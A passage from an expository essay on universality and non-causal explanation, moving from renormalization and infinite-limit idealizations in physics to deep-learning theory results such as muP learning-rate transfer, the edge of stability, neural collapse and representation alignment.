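where $\theta$ is the neuron's position in its firing cycle and $I$ is the rescaled current above the threshold. The firing rate is proportional to $\sqrt{I}$, so four times the excess current doubles it. Ross argued that this reduction explains why such different neurons behave alike, because it shows how the differences between them drop out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists her case and Chirimuuta's among the candidates for non-causal explanation.

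The philosophers Carl Craver and David Kaplan want models in neuroscience to describe mechanisms. Craver had even called Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's celebrated model of the nerve impulse a "mechanism sketch", because it gave a role to ion channels without specifying the molecular machinery that opens and closes them. Critics objected that adding detail can make an explanation worse. In a 2020 reply, Craver and Kaplan said that a mechanist wants more *relevant* detail, not more detail of every kind. (Povich's broader common-features account leaves room for non-causal explanations as well.)

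The reply answers the charge that mechanists want pointless detail, but they still need a test for which details are relevant. Quantum effects make some difference to almost everything, yet mechanists don't usually want to include them. For Class I neurons, the mathematical reduction provides this test by identifying the differences that vanish near the threshold.

However, researchers can intervene on whether a neuron belongs to Class I. In standard computer models, adding a certain kind of potassium current can turn a Class I neuron into a Class II neuron, which begins firing at a definite rate. A mechanist can therefore explain why a particular neuron is in Class I by describing its channels, but Ross's explanation better accounts for why all Class I neurons follow the same square-root law.

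### Swapping the activation function

Artificial networks are ideal for Woodward's test because an experimenter can change any weight, training example or training step and rerun everything else exactly as before.

A network with a single unit is enough to show how the positions differ. The unit sums its weighted inputs to get $z$ and outputs $\varphi(z)$, where $\varphi$ is the activation function. The inputs vary independently along many directions, with variance $k^{-b}$ in the $k$-th direction. These variances are the spectrum of the data, and a larger $b$ means that fewer directions account for most of the variation. The unit's weights start at zero, and it has to learn a small target signal that depends equally on every direction.

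If $\varphi(0) = 0$ and $z$ stays small, the activation function is nearly a straight line with some slope $g$. Gradient descent then reduces the error in direction $k$ at a rate proportional to $g^2 k^{-b}$. With a small learning rate $\eta$, the loss after a large number of steps $t$ is

$$L(t) \propto \sum_k k^{-b}\, e^{-2\eta g^2 k^{-b} t} \propto (g^2 t)^{-(1 - 1/b)}.$$

Suppose $b = 2$, so the loss falls as $t^{-1/2}$. The experimenter starts with the tanh function, whose slope at zero is 1, and replaces it with a logistic function shifted to pass through zero, whose slope there is 1/4. Learning becomes sixteen times slower, and the loss at any late step is four times as large, but the exponent is still 1/2. Stretching the tanh curve's time axis by a factor of sixteen puts it on top of the logistic curve. If the experimenter keeps tanh and changes the data so that $b = 3$, the exponent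 rises to 2/3.

| Position | Is the explanation causal? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Woodward's intervention test | Yes | Changing $b$ changes the exponent; changing $\varphi$ with $b$ fixed does not |
| Strevens | Yes, if the two networks count as neighbors | Removing $\varphi$ from the account still leaves enough to derive the exponent |
| Batterman's original argument | No | The explanation leaves out $\varphi$ and the individual weights |
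| Reutlinger | Not as an explanation of why the two networks agree | Stretching the time axis relates two descriptions, not two events |
| Sullivan | Nothing rules it out | The rescaled curve still describes a training run |
| Franklin | Leaves this open | The formula reduces to updates of single weights, but covers more networks than any one record of them |
| Craver and Kaplan | Yes, and mechanistic | It describes how the weights change and omits only irrelevant detail |

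Both networks learn from the same data, so a supporter of the causal reading could also call the spectrum a common cause of their agreement.

In one respect, the network is harder to classify than a fluid. Sullivan points out that the RG explanation would fail if the laws of physics were different, whereas 23 strawberries would still not divide evenly by three. The formula for $L(t)$ follows from the rule for updating the weights, so it would hold on any computer that followed the rule, even under different physical laws. Woodward's proposal about mathematical links therefore makes the explanation look non-causal, even though $b$ passes his intervention test. But the weights at each step also produce the weights at the next, in one direction and over time, as Reutlinger says causes do. A billiard ball's speed after a collision also follows mathematically once we assume Newton's laws, and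 we still say the collision caused it.

The choice of label makes little difference to the experimenter, since every position in the table is compatible with the same results. What the experimenter wants to know matters more. Changing the data shows what controls this network's exponent. The formula is more useful than another dozen swaps for predicting which other networks will share that exponent, because it gives the condition that an activation function has to meet. The function $\varphi(z) = z^3$ fails this condition because its slope at zero is zero, so a unit whose weights start at zero never learns.

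Two of the accounts contain practical advice. Woodward requires an intervention to act only through the feature under study, which is easy to get wrong. Blurring photographs makes their spectrum steeper, but it may also remove details that the network needs to recognize the objects, so a change in the exponent could come from either the steeper spectrum or the lost details. Strevens's requirement of cohesion suggests testing activation functions that lie between those already tried. With $\varphi(z) = (1-m)z + mz^3$, the exponent is 1/2 for every $m$ below 1, as long as $z$ stays small enough. At $m = 0.9$, however, learning is a hundred times slower than at $m = 0$, so an experimenter who trained both networks for the same number of steps could easily conclude that the exponent had changed.

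## Infinite limits and finite systems

Most proofs of universality concern infinitely large systems. Real fluids have finitely many molecules and real networks have finitely many units, so it isn't obvious how the proofs explain anything about them.

### Why physicists use infinite systems

Physicists calculate a magnet's properties from a sum with one term for each arrangement of its spins. Each term varies smoothly with temperature, so any finite sum of them does too. Strictly speaking, therefore, only an infinite magnet has a critical point, where the magnetization stays at exactly zero down to some temperature and then suddenly starts to grow as a power law.

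Another reason the RG requires an infinite limit is that each step shortens the correlation length, so only a system where that length is infinite can keep flowing toward the critical fixed point. In a vessel one centimeter across, with molecules about 0.3 nanometers apart, the block size can double only about 25 times before one block fills the vessel.

Batterman concludes that the infinite idealization is "necessary if one is to locate the fixed points". He also applies the explanation to real fluids. A real fluid near its critical point starts out close to an infinite critical system, and he explains its behavior by the flow near the fixed point. But many philosophers require the claims in an explanation to be at least approximately true, and the number of molecules in a real fluid is not even approximately infinite.

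### Fixed points as tools

The philosopher Margaret Morrison argues that fixed points are indispensable for explaining universality and that finite systems can't supply them. Some philosophers hold that we should believe in whatever our best explanations require. On that principle, critical phenomena would involve something beyond the finite collections of atoms that physics describes.

Saatsi and Reutlinger (2017), in *Taking Reductionism to the Limit*, accept that fixed points are indispensable but reject the antireductionist conclusion. They adopt Woodward's view that an explanation shows what its outcome depends on, and add that it commits us only to those things. Critical exponents depend on a system's dimension, its symmetry and the range of its forces, all of which finite systems have. The fixed point is a tool for working out these dependencies, and nobody explains an exponent by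 asking what would have happened if the fixed point had been different.

This last step doesn't quite follow. Physicists do compare fixed points when they explain why the exponents change below four dimensions. But the change of dimension causes the flow to move from one fixed point to the other, so Saatsi and Reutlinger can still treat the fixed point as a stage in the calculation.

Saatsi and Reutlinger's reply works better against Morrison than against Batterman, who already agrees that atomic theory is right about what fluids are made of. He objects that atomic theory can't explain universality without borrowing the idea of a fixed point. They leave this partly open, but doubt that it shows anything special about the RG. The explanation of why no walk can cross each of Königsberg's bridges exactly once also relies on a mathematical property that isn't part of the physics of stone and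 mortar.

### Passing close to the fixed point

Wu (2021), in *Explaining Universality*, argues that the explanation doesn't need infinite systems. Wu uses two examples from the philosopher John Norton to show that a limit can be a good or a bad guide to the systems that approach it. As a sphere of radius 1 stretches into a longer and longer capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 2, the ratio for an infinite cylinder. If the same sphere stretches into a longer and longer ellipsoid instead, its shape also approaches an infinite cylinder, but the ratio approaches $3\pi/4$, or about 2.36. Using the infinite cylinder's ratio to estimate a very long ellipsoid's surface area from its volume would therefore give an answer about 15 percent too low.

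Critical systems resemble the ellipsoid in that a system at its critical point flows to the critical fixed point, but a system even slightly off it never does. Wu replies that this matters only if reaching the fixed point is what explains universality. Physicists calculate the exponents from how the transformation acts on systems near the fixed point, and experimenters measure them at temperatures near the critical one. According to Wu, a system needs a path that enters a region close enough to the fixed point for reliable exponents and stays there for many steps. Wu calls this the linearization* property, with an asterisk to distinguish it from linearization in general.

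Wu then proves that a system tuned exactly to its critical point flows to a given fixed point if and only if slightly mistuned versions of it pass arbitrarily close to that fixed point, and stay that close for arbitrarily many steps, when the mistuning is small enough. The two properties therefore sort systems into the same universality classes.

Kenneth Wilson and John Kogut had described the same behavior with a ball on a mountain ridge. A ball released exactly on the ridge rolls along it to a saddle point and stops. If the ball starts slightly to one side, it follows the ridge, slows down where the ground is nearly flat, and eventually rolls into the valley. In the three-dimensional Ising class, starting ten times closer to the critical temperature keeps the system near the fixed point for about two more doublings of scale.

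The proof assumes four conditions. The first is that, after any amount of coarse-graining, some mistuned versions remain as close to the critical system as we like. The second is that a version that starts closer never ends up farther away. The other two concern the shape of the region around the fixed point. Wu finds support for the first condition in a result about the Ising model, but nobody has shown that all four hold for real substances, or settled how to measure the distance between two Hamiltonians.

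Batterman objects that we must know where the fixed point is before we can describe the region around it. Wu answers that a series of mistuned systems could locate it, if each started closer to its critical point than the last and went through more steps of coarse-graining.

Wu's argument has a gap because it treats these mistuned systems as finite. Their correlation length is finite, but so is that of an infinite magnet slightly above its critical temperature. To cover a real vessel of fluid, the argument also needs finite-size crossover, which Wu mentions in a footnote. A finite system behaves like an infinite one as long as its correlation length is much smaller than the system. For the one-centimeter vessel, leaving gravity aside, this condition fails only within about one part in a trillion of the critical temperature. Even Hocken and Moldover, whose fluids had correlation lengths of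 roughly a tenth of a micrometer or more, did not come nearly that close. With this addition, Wu's position on fluids is the stronger one. Studying the infinite system may still be the easiest way to find the fixed point, but the exponents describe how finite fluids behave as they flow past that point under renormalization.

### Random networks of infinite width

For neural networks, the most studied limit is infinite width, where width is the number of units in each hidden layer. The simplest case is a network with one hidden layer and random weights,

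$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, \varphi(w_i \cdot x),$$

where $n$ is the width, $w_i$ holds the weights into unit $i$, and $a_i$ is the weight from that unit to the output. For a fixed input, the output is a sum of independent random terms, so by the central limit theorem its distribution across seeds approaches a Gaussian as $n$ grows. The outputs for several inputs become jointly Gaussian. Mathematicians call a random function of this kind a Gaussian process. If the $a_i$ have mean 0 and variance 1, the function

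$$K(x, x') = \mathbb{E}\big[\varphi(w \cdot x)\,\varphi(w \cdot x')\big],$$

known as the kernel, determines everything else about it. Radford Neal discovered this in the 1990s, and others later extended it to deeper networks. The rest of the distribution of the $a_i$ is irrelevant in this limit, but the activation function $\varphi$ is not, because it remains in the kernel.

We can calculate how quickly a network approaches the limit. Suppose the weights are Gaussian, $\varphi$ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the input is scaled so that each $w_i \cdot x$ has variance 1. The excess kurtosis of the output, which is zero for a Gaussian, is then $15/n$, or 0.15 at width 100 and 0.0015 at width 10,000. The kernel of a single random network, averaged over its own $n$ units, converges more slowly. $K(x,x)$ typically differs from its infinite-width value by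 a relative error of $\sqrt{5/n}$, or 22 percent at width 100 and 2.2 percent at width 10,000.

### Two limits for training

How a network trains depends on how its scale changes with width. Suppose we keep the factor $1/\sqrt{n}$ and take a step of gradient descent. Each unit has only a small influence on the output, so its weights receive a small gradient and its activity changes by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Together, the $n$ small changes substantially change the output. As $n$ goes to infinity, the network learns to fit its data while its hidden representations stay as they were at the start.

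The tangent kernel measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output for another. In the neural tangent kernel limit, this kernel stays fixed throughout training, so the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features, which theorists can solve. But if trained networks share learned representations, this limit can't explain why, because networks in the limit don't learn representations.

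The maximal-update parameterization, or μP, avoids this by changing the scaling. For a network with one hidden layer, it replaces $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $1/n$ and multiplies the learning rate by $n$:

| | Tangent-kernel scaling | μP |
|---|---|---|
| Factor in front of the sum | $1/\sqrt{n}$ | $1/n$ |
| Learning rate | $\eta$ | $\eta n$ |
| Change in one unit's activity per step | about $1/\sqrt{n}$ | about 1 |
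| Change in the output per step | about 1 | about 1 |

Under μP, each unit changes by about the same amount in a network of width 10,000 as in one of width 100. The output starts near zero, and the units can adapt to the data at any width. Simon and colleagues describe such a network by the changing distribution of its units rather than following individual units. This description is a more promising explanation of why the seed might not matter, since different seeds can produce different units but nearly the same distribution.

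Simon and colleagues illustrate the two kinds of training with a network 200 units wide, trained to imitate a smaller network with three hidden units. When they multiply its output by 0.1, its weights grow and cluster around the directions of those three units. When they multiply it by 30, the weights barely move, even though the loss falls. A real network therefore has more than one infinite version, just as Norton's sphere can become either a capsule or an ellipsoid, so a theorist has to choose the limit that preserves the behavior being studied.

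### When there is more data than width

Large language models have hundreds of billions of weights, but they train on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the width of each layer is far smaller than the number of tokens. Many infinite-width theorems fix the dataset and then let the width grow without bound, so the width becomes far larger than the dataset.

The order can matter a great deal. Suppose we train only the output weights of the ReLU network. With 10,000 hidden units, it has 10,000 trainable weights, so it generally can't fit a million arbitrary labels. The infinitely wide network can fit them all, provided no two inputs are multiples of each other. The two networks therefore behave quite differently on the dataset as a whole, even though each entry of the kernel at width 10,000 may be within a few percent of its limit.

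Simon and colleagues note that taking the number of parameters to infinity with a fixed dataset can't reproduce how loss falls with model size, so they suggest letting data and parameters grow together at a fixed ratio. Much of this work relies on what they call the Discretization Hypothesis, the belief that a practical network is a noisy, finite approximation to an infinite one, as a weather model on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. They say nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise or proved it. It would be false if being finite gave networks some general benefit they couldn't get any other way.

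### Learning-rate transfer

Engineers already rely on something like this hypothesis when they choose a learning rate. Trying many values on a large model is expensive, so they find the best value for a narrow model and use it for a wide one. This works only if the best learning rate stays nearly the same as the width increases, which it often does under μP. Greg Yang and colleagues showed in 2022 that the method works for language models as large as GPT-3, but later studies of language and image models had mixed results.

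Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under $\mu$P*, gave the first proof, for networks with any number of layers but no activation functions. With a single training example and one step of training, the proof is easy to follow. The output after the step is a polynomial in the learning rate $\eta$. As the width grows, the coefficient of $\eta^k$ shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, so only the linear term survives:

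$$f \approx L\,\frac{\|x\|^2}{d}\,y\,\eta.$$

Here $L$ is the number of trained layers, $d$ is the number of input values and $y$ is the target. The best learning rate takes the output straight to $y$, so it is $d/(L\|x\|^2)$, which doesn't depend on the width. The error is at most of order $n^{-1/2}$, a bound that shrinks tenfold as the width grows from 100 to 10,000. Hayou also proves that the best rate converges for any fixed number of steps, and that under the standard scaling it falls toward zero as the width grows.

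In the tangent-kernel scaling, the best learning rate rises with width. *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (2025) attributes this to feature learning weakening as the ratio of width to input dimension increases. Its theory covers finite values of that ratio and also reproduces the nearly constant best learning rate under μP.

Convergence alone doesn't make transfer useful, because the best learning rate might converge too slowly. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, compare three gaps at width $n$:

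- $a_n$ is the difference between the best loss at width $n$ and the best loss at infinite width.
- $b_n$ is the difference between the best learning rates at those two widths.
- $c_n$ is the loss that an infinitely wide network would suffer from using the rate tuned at width $n$.

Near its minimum, the loss is roughly quadratic in the learning rate, so $c_n$ is proportional to $b_n^2$. Transfer is fast if $c_n$ shrinks faster than $a_n$. If $a_n$ falls as $n^{-\alpha}$ and $b_n$ as $n^{-\beta}$, this requires $\beta > \alpha/2$. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, under the same condition, tuning a small model and transferring the result eventually works better than tuning the large model directly with the same computing budget.

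They found both fast and slow transfer. In a linear model on random features, where they tuned a penalty on large weights instead of the learning rate, a tenfold increase in width shrinks $a_n$ about tenfold and the bound on $c_n$ a hundredfold. But when they trained a two-layer ReLU network to classify points as inside or outside a ball, its best learning rate kept drifting as width increased, and transfer had no measurable advantage even under μP. On another task, the best learning rate for a two-layer network shifted abruptly at width 8,192.

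Ghosh and colleagues also trained small transformers on Wikipedia text, with widths from 128 to 2,048. The reducible part of the loss fell with width $n$ as $n^{-0.52}$, so it shrank only about fourfold over this range. The learning rate tuned at width 128 was essentially optimal at every larger width. The narrow network's best learning rate was therefore an excellent approximation to the wide network's, even though its loss was a poor one.

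One proposed explanation for why the best learning rate transfers across widths is that most of the improvement during training comes from a few directions in each weight matrix, which behave almost identically at every width and largely determine that rate. Wider networks improve mainly in the many remaining directions, where the learning rate matters less. In the transformers tested, the leading 60 directions accounted for most of the fall in loss and changed little with width. The evidence is qualitative, with a width-2,048 network standing in for an infinite one. Transfer also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. It was nearly perfect with Adam, but with a newer optimizer called Muon, the improvement was spread over more directions and the rate tuned at width 128 became noticeably worse for wide networks.

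These results don't account for the length of training, which usually grows with the model. Hayou's proof holds the number of steps fixed as the width increases. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) studies the case where both grow together, starting with shallow linear networks.

### When a limit can explain

A limit can explain what a finite network does if the behavior already appears at the network's actual size, and if we can bound how far it is from its limiting value. For a behavior $B$ in a network of width $n$, trained on $P$ examples for $T$ steps, we need

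$$|B(n, P, T) - B_\infty| \le \varepsilon(n, P, T),$$

with $\varepsilon$ small for the values of $n$, $P$ and $T$ that engineers really use. A theorem that only promises convergence as $n$ goes to infinity doesn't provide this, and neither does a series of measurements at smaller widths. Someone who had tuned the network whose best learning rate shifted at width 8,192 using only narrower versions would have had no warning of the shift.

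## What has been derived for neural networks

Most claims that networks behave alike rest on measurements of particular trained networks. In a few cases, theorists have derived why differences in architecture, data or random seed should leave a behavior unchanged. These derivations vary in how much they assume and in how closely the networks they cover resemble those used in practice.

### The edge of stability

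Near the bottom of a smooth valley, the loss is roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda x^2$, where $x$ is the distance from the bottom and $\lambda$ is the curvature. A step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies that distance by a fixed number:

$$x' = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,x.$$

At $\eta = 0.02$ and $\lambda = 90$, the multiplier $1 - \eta\lambda$ is −0.8, so the weights jump from one side of the valley to the other but still settle. At $\lambda = 110$ it is −1.2, and after twenty steps their distance from the minimum has grown 38-fold. The weights diverge once $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$, which is 100 here. A network's loss has a different curvature in each direction, and researchers call the largest the sharpness. The classical advice is therefore to keep the sharpness below $2/\eta$.

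Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, studied full-batch gradient descent, which computes every step from the whole training set. They found that the sharpness usually rises to this limit of $2/\eta$ and then hovers at or just above it, while the loss keeps falling unevenly. They observed this in eleven fully connected and convolutional networks with various activation functions, in standard image classifiers, and in a transformer trained on text. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, the sharpness climbed again and stopped at the new limit.

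On a perfectly quadratic loss, these networks would have diverged. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained why they don't by keeping the next term in the expansion of the loss. Let $x$ be the displacement along the sharpest direction and $s$ the amount by which the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$. Then, approximately,

$$x_{t+1} = -(1 + \eta s_t)\,x_t, \qquad s_{t+1} = s_t + \eta\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}q\,x_t^2\right).$$

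Here $p$ is the rate at which ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and $q$ measures how steeply the sharpness varies with the weights. When $s$ is positive, the oscillation in $x$ grows. Once $x^2$ exceeds $2p/q$, the oscillation starts to push the weights toward flatter regions. The sharpness then drops below $2/\eta$, the oscillation dies down, and the cycle begins again. Ecologists use the same mathematics to model predator and prey populations.

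In these equations, the architecture and the data matter only through $p$ and $q$, which determine how far the sharpness swings but not where it is centered. The oscillation returns to its original size over a full cycle, so the steps that enlarge it must balance the steps that shrink it. The average of $s$ is therefore close to zero whatever $p$ and $q$ are. Two different networks trained at $\eta = 0.02$ should both have an average sharpness of about 100. Damian and colleagues trained a network at this rate on small color photographs, and its sharpness hovered around that value after about 2,200 steps.

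The derivation assumes that only one direction is unstable at a time. This assumption can fail later in training, when the next few curvatures also rise to near $2/\eta$, as Cohen and colleagues found. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) is more general. It averages out the oscillations to predict the path training follows over long periods. Its predictions match real networks well, but get worse at large learning rates and may fail for networks with ReLU units. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the same $2/\eta$ threshold from a quantity defined on each step between successive sets of weights.

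The ceiling on sharpness depends on the training method. Momentum carries over part of the previous steps. At the common setting of 0.9, standard momentum raises the ceiling to $3.8/\eta$, while Nesterov's version lowers it to about $1.36/\eta$. When each step uses only a small batch of examples, as in nearly all practical training, the sharpness need not settle at any fixed value. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) therefore measures the curvature along the direction of the noisy step when batches are small.

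The derivation also doesn't explain why the sharpness rises, because Damian and colleagues assume that $p$ is positive. When Cohen and colleagues trained an image classifier with steps too small to reach the edge of stability, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. They also found less sharpening in wider networks, and none occurs in the infinite-width limit with a fixed tangent kernel.

Theorists have proved that the sharpness rises in some simple models, including the two-layer linear networks listed in *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026). The theorem in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) covers a small nonlinear classifier with a learning rate of at least 0.9 and a narrow range of starting weights. The sharpness rises in this classifier because training examples move toward the decision boundary, where the loss curves most. Nobody has shown that transformers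 sharpen for the same reason, and Simon and colleagues list a quantitative explanation of sharpening in realistic networks as an open problem.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, used experiments to separate the rise in sharpness from the ceiling it reaches. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small vision transformer with ten optimizers that weight past gradients differently. After they rescaled the learning rates to account for how much each optimizer amplifies a steady gradient, the sharpness curves of all ten nearly coincided below the edge, but the curve differed between architectures. The rise therefore depends on the architecture and hardly at all on the optimizer. Changing the optimizer does change the ceiling, which is the same across architectures.

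### Neural collapse

An image classifier's last hidden layer turns each image into a point in a high-dimensional space, and the output layer uses that point to choose a class. In 2020 Papyan and colleagues found that, by the end of training, all the points for one class lie close together, and the class averages are equally far from their common center and from one another. The averages of three classes form an equilateral triangle, and those of four form a regular tetrahedron. This is called neural collapse. According to Simon and colleagues, later theorists explained it as the arrangement that minimizes cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, plus a small penalty on large weights, known as weight decay.

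To simplify the argument, suppose the layers below the last can send each training image to any point. Training then reduces to choosing the points and output weights that minimize the loss plus a penalty on their size. Cross-entropy is a convex function of a point's position, so moving every point in a class to the class average can't increase the average loss. The move also reduces the penalty, unless the points already coincided. At the minimum, therefore, each class occupies a single point.

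If every class has the same number of examples, nothing in the problem favors one class over another, and the best arrangement treats them all alike. Let the class averages $m_1, \dots, m_C$ have length $r$ and the same angle $\theta$ between every pair. Then

$$0 \le \Big\|\sum_c m_c\Big\|^2 = C r^2\big[1 + (C-1)\cos\theta\big], \qquad \text{so} \qquad \cos\theta \ge -\frac{1}{C-1}.$$

The widest possible separation for a given length makes this an equality, which for ten classes means an angle of about 96 degrees.

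This argument doesn't depend on the architecture or on the content of the images, and the seed affects only how the whole arrangement is rotated. A network trained on ten breeds of dog and another trained on ten kinds of vehicle would end with the same geometry, each with its classes equally far apart. Neural collapse therefore can't explain why two networks both represent a wolf as more similar to a husky than to a truck.

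Other details do matter. Unequal classes remove the symmetry. The arrangement also needs at least $C - 1$ dimensions, and a language model that chooses among 50,000 tokens usually has far fewer units than that in its last layer. In the layers below, classes separate gradually with depth, but for this Simon and colleagues cite only a model that reproduces the qualitative pattern.

### Two points moving in a hidden layer

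Van Rossem and Saxe (2024, *When Representations Align*) model hidden layers in general by splitting a network into an encoder, which turns inputs into representations, and a decoder, which turns representations into outputs. They assume only that both maps are smooth and flexible. If two inputs have nearby representations, both maps are approximately linear in the region between them. They then apply gradient descent directly to the slopes of these linear maps, as if the network could adjust them freely. In this model, the architecture affects the dynamics only through how fast the encoder and decoder each learn.

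If the initial weights are small, the distance between the two representations $h_1$ and $h_2$ ends up satisfying

$$\|h_1 - h_2\|^2 = c\,\|x_1 - x_2\|\,\|y_1 - y_2\|,$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the inputs, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are their target outputs, and $c$ is the square root of the encoder's learning speed divided by the decoder's. Making the targets four times as far apart should double the distance between the representations. Inputs with the same target should merge, however different they look. If the initial weights are large, the final distance depends instead on the random starting point, so the seed continues to matter.

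Once van Rossem and Saxe had fitted the two speeds, the theory matched the whole course of learning in networks trained on two data points, across several architectures and activation functions. They also tested the XOR task, which has four inputs and two outputs. A twenty-layer network merged both pairs of inputs that shared an output, as predicted, but a two-layer network merged only one pair. Even in the twenty-layer network, the theory was accurate only in the second half of the layers.

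The results were weaker on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. For 100 images, the correlation between predicted and measured distances was 0.70, or 0.51 without pairs showing the same digit. The theory describes two points in isolation, while in a real dataset every point interacts with thousands of others. Van Rossem and Saxe say there is no clear way to extend the theory to larger datasets.

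Their central assumption is that the details of a flexible network affect learning only through two speeds. They compare the consequences of this assumption with experiment but don't show that it is true. The failure of the two-layer network suggests that the assumption requires a very flexible network, but the theory gives no way to calculate how much flexibility is enough.

### Renormalizing what a network can't learn

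To apply the renormalization group to a neural network, theorists must first decide what scale means for the network. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* that the direction in which to coarse-grain is less obvious for networks than in nature, and don't claim that networks are strictly renormalizable. One possible scale is how easily a network learns different patterns.

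Any function of the data is a sum of patterns called the eigenmodes of the kernel, numbered here from the easiest to learn. An infinitely wide network that behaves as a Gaussian process learns a fraction of each one,

$$\text{fraction of mode } k \text{ learned} = \frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k + \kappa/P},$$

where $\lambda_k$ is now the mode's eigenvalue, $P$ is the number of training examples, and $\kappa$, the ridge parameter, is the tolerance for errors on the training data. If $\lambda_k$ is ten times $\kappa/P$, the network learns 91 percent of the mode. If it is a tenth of $\kappa/P$, the network learns 9 percent.

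*Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes* (Howard, Jefferson and colleagues, 2024) coarse-grains by averaging over the modes that the network can't learn, then calculates how these affect the modes it can learn. When the unlearnable modes are uncorrelated, they only change the ridge parameter, so a single number captures all their detail. When they are correlated, the ridge parameter also comes to depend on the input. The method has no rescaling step, so it doesn't sort perturbations into relevant and irrelevant ones.

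Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, add that step. They assume that the eigenvalues fall as $k^{-(1+a)}$ and the squared strengths of the same modes in the target function as $k^{-(1+b)}$. Each step removes the highest remaining modes, then stretches the numbering so that the cutoff returns to its old position. The flow stops at the boundary between unlearnable and learnable modes,

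$$k_P = (P/\kappa)^{1/(1+a)}.$$

With $a = 0.2$, ten times as much data moves this boundary up by a factor of about 6.8.

They then add a small interaction between the modes, of strength $U$, which can represent either the effect of finite width or a change to the loss function. Averaging over modes and rescaling makes $U$ grow, so $U$ is relevant. But more data moves the boundary closer to the cutoff, which leaves fewer steps in which $U$ can grow. Two networks that differ in $U$ may therefore learn quite differently from a small dataset and almost identically from a very large one, where both approach the fixed point that describes a Gaussian process.

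The approach can be very slow. In Peraza Coppola and colleagues' example with $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.3$, the slowest-falling part of the loss shrinks as $P^{-1/6}$, while the slowest correction due to $U$ shrinks as $P^{-1/3}$. A million times as much data therefore makes that correction only ten times smaller relative to the loss. They warn that the corrections may be significant at any realistic dataset size.

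They also describe where the analogy with physics fails. In a magnet, interactions are local and the same at every position, but the interaction between a network's modes has neither property. The modes are also discrete. As a result, different effects of the same interaction grow at different rates, so they replace the single scaling dimension with a range, which they call a scaling interval. When $a = 0.2$ and $b = 1.2$, for example, doubling the scale multiplies the effects of $U$ by anything from 2.6 to 5.3. The flow equations also change with scale and have no counterpart to the fixed point that determines the exponents of three-dimensional magnets.

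So far, the evidence comes from simulations of the model. In one, Peraza Coppola and colleagues used the flow to adjust the settings of a system with 500 training examples to match one with 1,000. The two systems' errors then agreed on the modes they shared. Without the adjustment, the smaller system did worse. The researchers leave the comparison with real networks to future work.

Even if that comparison succeeds, the theory won't show that architecture is irrelevant to the learning curve. The exponent $a$ depends on the architecture as well as the data, so a transformer and a convolutional network with different values of $a$ would have different limiting exponents. The calculation also starts from a limit in which networks don't learn features and adds only weak corrections to that limit.

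### Shared representations in linear networks

The strongest theorem about representations concerns deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no activation functions. Such a network computes a linear map, and infinitely many choices of weights produce the same map. Suppose it has a single unit in each of two layers, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, and the correct product is $w_1w_2 = 4$. The pairs (4, 1), (2, 2) and (½, 8) all give the right answer, and the seed affects which pair of weights full-batch gradient descent finds.

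Stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a few examples, favors the second pair, (2, 2). If the labels contain noise, the gradients from individual examples remain nonzero after the average error has reached its minimum. Their average squared size is proportional to $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, which is 17 for the first pair, 8 for the second and about 64 for the third. To a first approximation, stochastic training minimizes the loss plus a small multiple of this quantity, so the weights drift along the bottom of the valley toward (2, 2). The drift is slow, and halving the learning rate makes it take about four times as many steps.

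With many units, different seeds can stretch the representation in different directions without affecting the output. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, prove that the same preference removes this freedom. (The "platonic" hypothesis is that large models trained on enough data converge on the same representations.) They place each linear network between two fixed, invertible matrices, which represent the rest of a larger architecture, and they let each network see the data through a different invertible transformation. For any two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, each in the form that each network sees, every layer $h_A$ of one network and every layer $h_B$ of the other satisfy

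$$h_B(x_1)\cdot h_B(x_2) = c_0\; h_A(x_1)\cdot h_A(x_2)$$

for some constant $c_0$. The two representations are therefore the same up to rotation and overall size.

The proof starts with any solution and changes two neighboring layers in ways that cancel out, so the output stays the same. Within each family of such changes, the squared gradients have a single minimum, where the gradients of the two layers balance. When this condition holds throughout the network, the representation's geometry does not depend on the seed, width, depth, surrounding matrices or transformation of the data. In an experiment described in *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025), two deep linear networks trained on randomly transformed MNIST images became aligned at every pair of layers.

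The theorem requires the remaining errors to be independent of the input. This holds when they are pure label noise, but generally not when the network is too simple for its task. Weight decay can also interfere, because it balances the sizes of the weights instead of their gradients, and these two conditions often conflict. In neural collapse, by contrast, weight decay helps produce the agreement.

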